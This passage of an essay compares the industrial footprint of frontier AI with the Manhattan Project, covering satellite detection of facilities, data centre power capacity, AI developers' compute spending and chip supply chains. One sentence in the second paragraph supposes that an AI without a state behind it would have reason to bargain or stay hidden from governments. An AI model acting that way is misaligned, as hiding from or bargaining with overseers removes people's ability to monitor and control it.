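Satellites are worse at showing what a building is for. Denain and Rivière note that converted car plants could make robots, and such a plant would look much the same from above. Epoch AI cannot tell from outside which AI systems a data centre is running. It also finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to track, and a centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would need only a small fraction of that power. Rivals would probably notice an industrial boom but might not know when its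 factories had started making weapons.

A powerful state can also protect facilities that its rivals can see, because few governments would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. An AI without a state behind it would not have this protection, which is another reason for it to bargain or stay hidden.

### AI needs heavy industry too

The AI workers in Cotra's argument would run on some of the largest industrial installations in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November, the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic use, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

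Wartime Oak Ridge drew an average of 269 megawatts at its peak, and its power lines could deliver 310. The fairest comparison is between the two sites' capacities, including cooling. Epoch AI normally adds about a fifth for cooling and other losses at sites like New Carlisle, which brings New Carlisle's capacity to about 1,240 megawatts, four times Oak Ridge's. The United States now generates roughly 500,000 megawatts on average, so New Carlisle could use about 0.25% of the national supply, a smaller share than Oak Ridge's 0.9% in August 1945.

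AI developers' accounts also show how much of the cost of artificial thinking is machinery. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Computing | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 70% | 30%, including all other costs | |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 62% | 23% | 15% |

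The Anthropic figures are the least certain because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. Its stock market filing gives firmer figures for the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) also reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of that.

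Computing's share of Anthropic's costs looks higher in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion, two thirds of them for computing. This share is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because adjusted figures usually leave out stock-based pay. Anthropic is now spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, close to the cost of the whole Manhattan Project.

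These shares are not directly comparable with the 9% that the Manhattan Project spent on laboratories. Groves's accounts separate places where people thought from places where machines made things, but a data centre is both, because its machines produce the thinking. Only part of that thinking goes into research. Of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, about $4.1 billion went to developing models and the rest to serving customers.

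The industry behind the data centres is just as specialised. In 2023 Shulman counted more than 70,000 people at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, compared with 45,000 building Hanford at the peak of construction. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines have thousands of parts, some of which only one supplier makes. A government that seized a data centre could run it, but could not expand it for long without that supply chain.

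Better software makes thinking less dependent on industry, because the same chips can do more of it. Shulman cited estimates that improved methods alone were halving the computing needed for a given result in less than a year. AI that did its own research might speed this up, and every existing data centre would benefit at once. He expects these gains to slow eventually as programs approach the best the hardware allows, after which more thinking would again require more chips.

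Until then, a country can have many good engineers and still be short of artificial ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. One site does not show China's total capacity, and Chinese developers can also spread their work over many smaller sites. But Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site with 7% of the record is more than two years behind.
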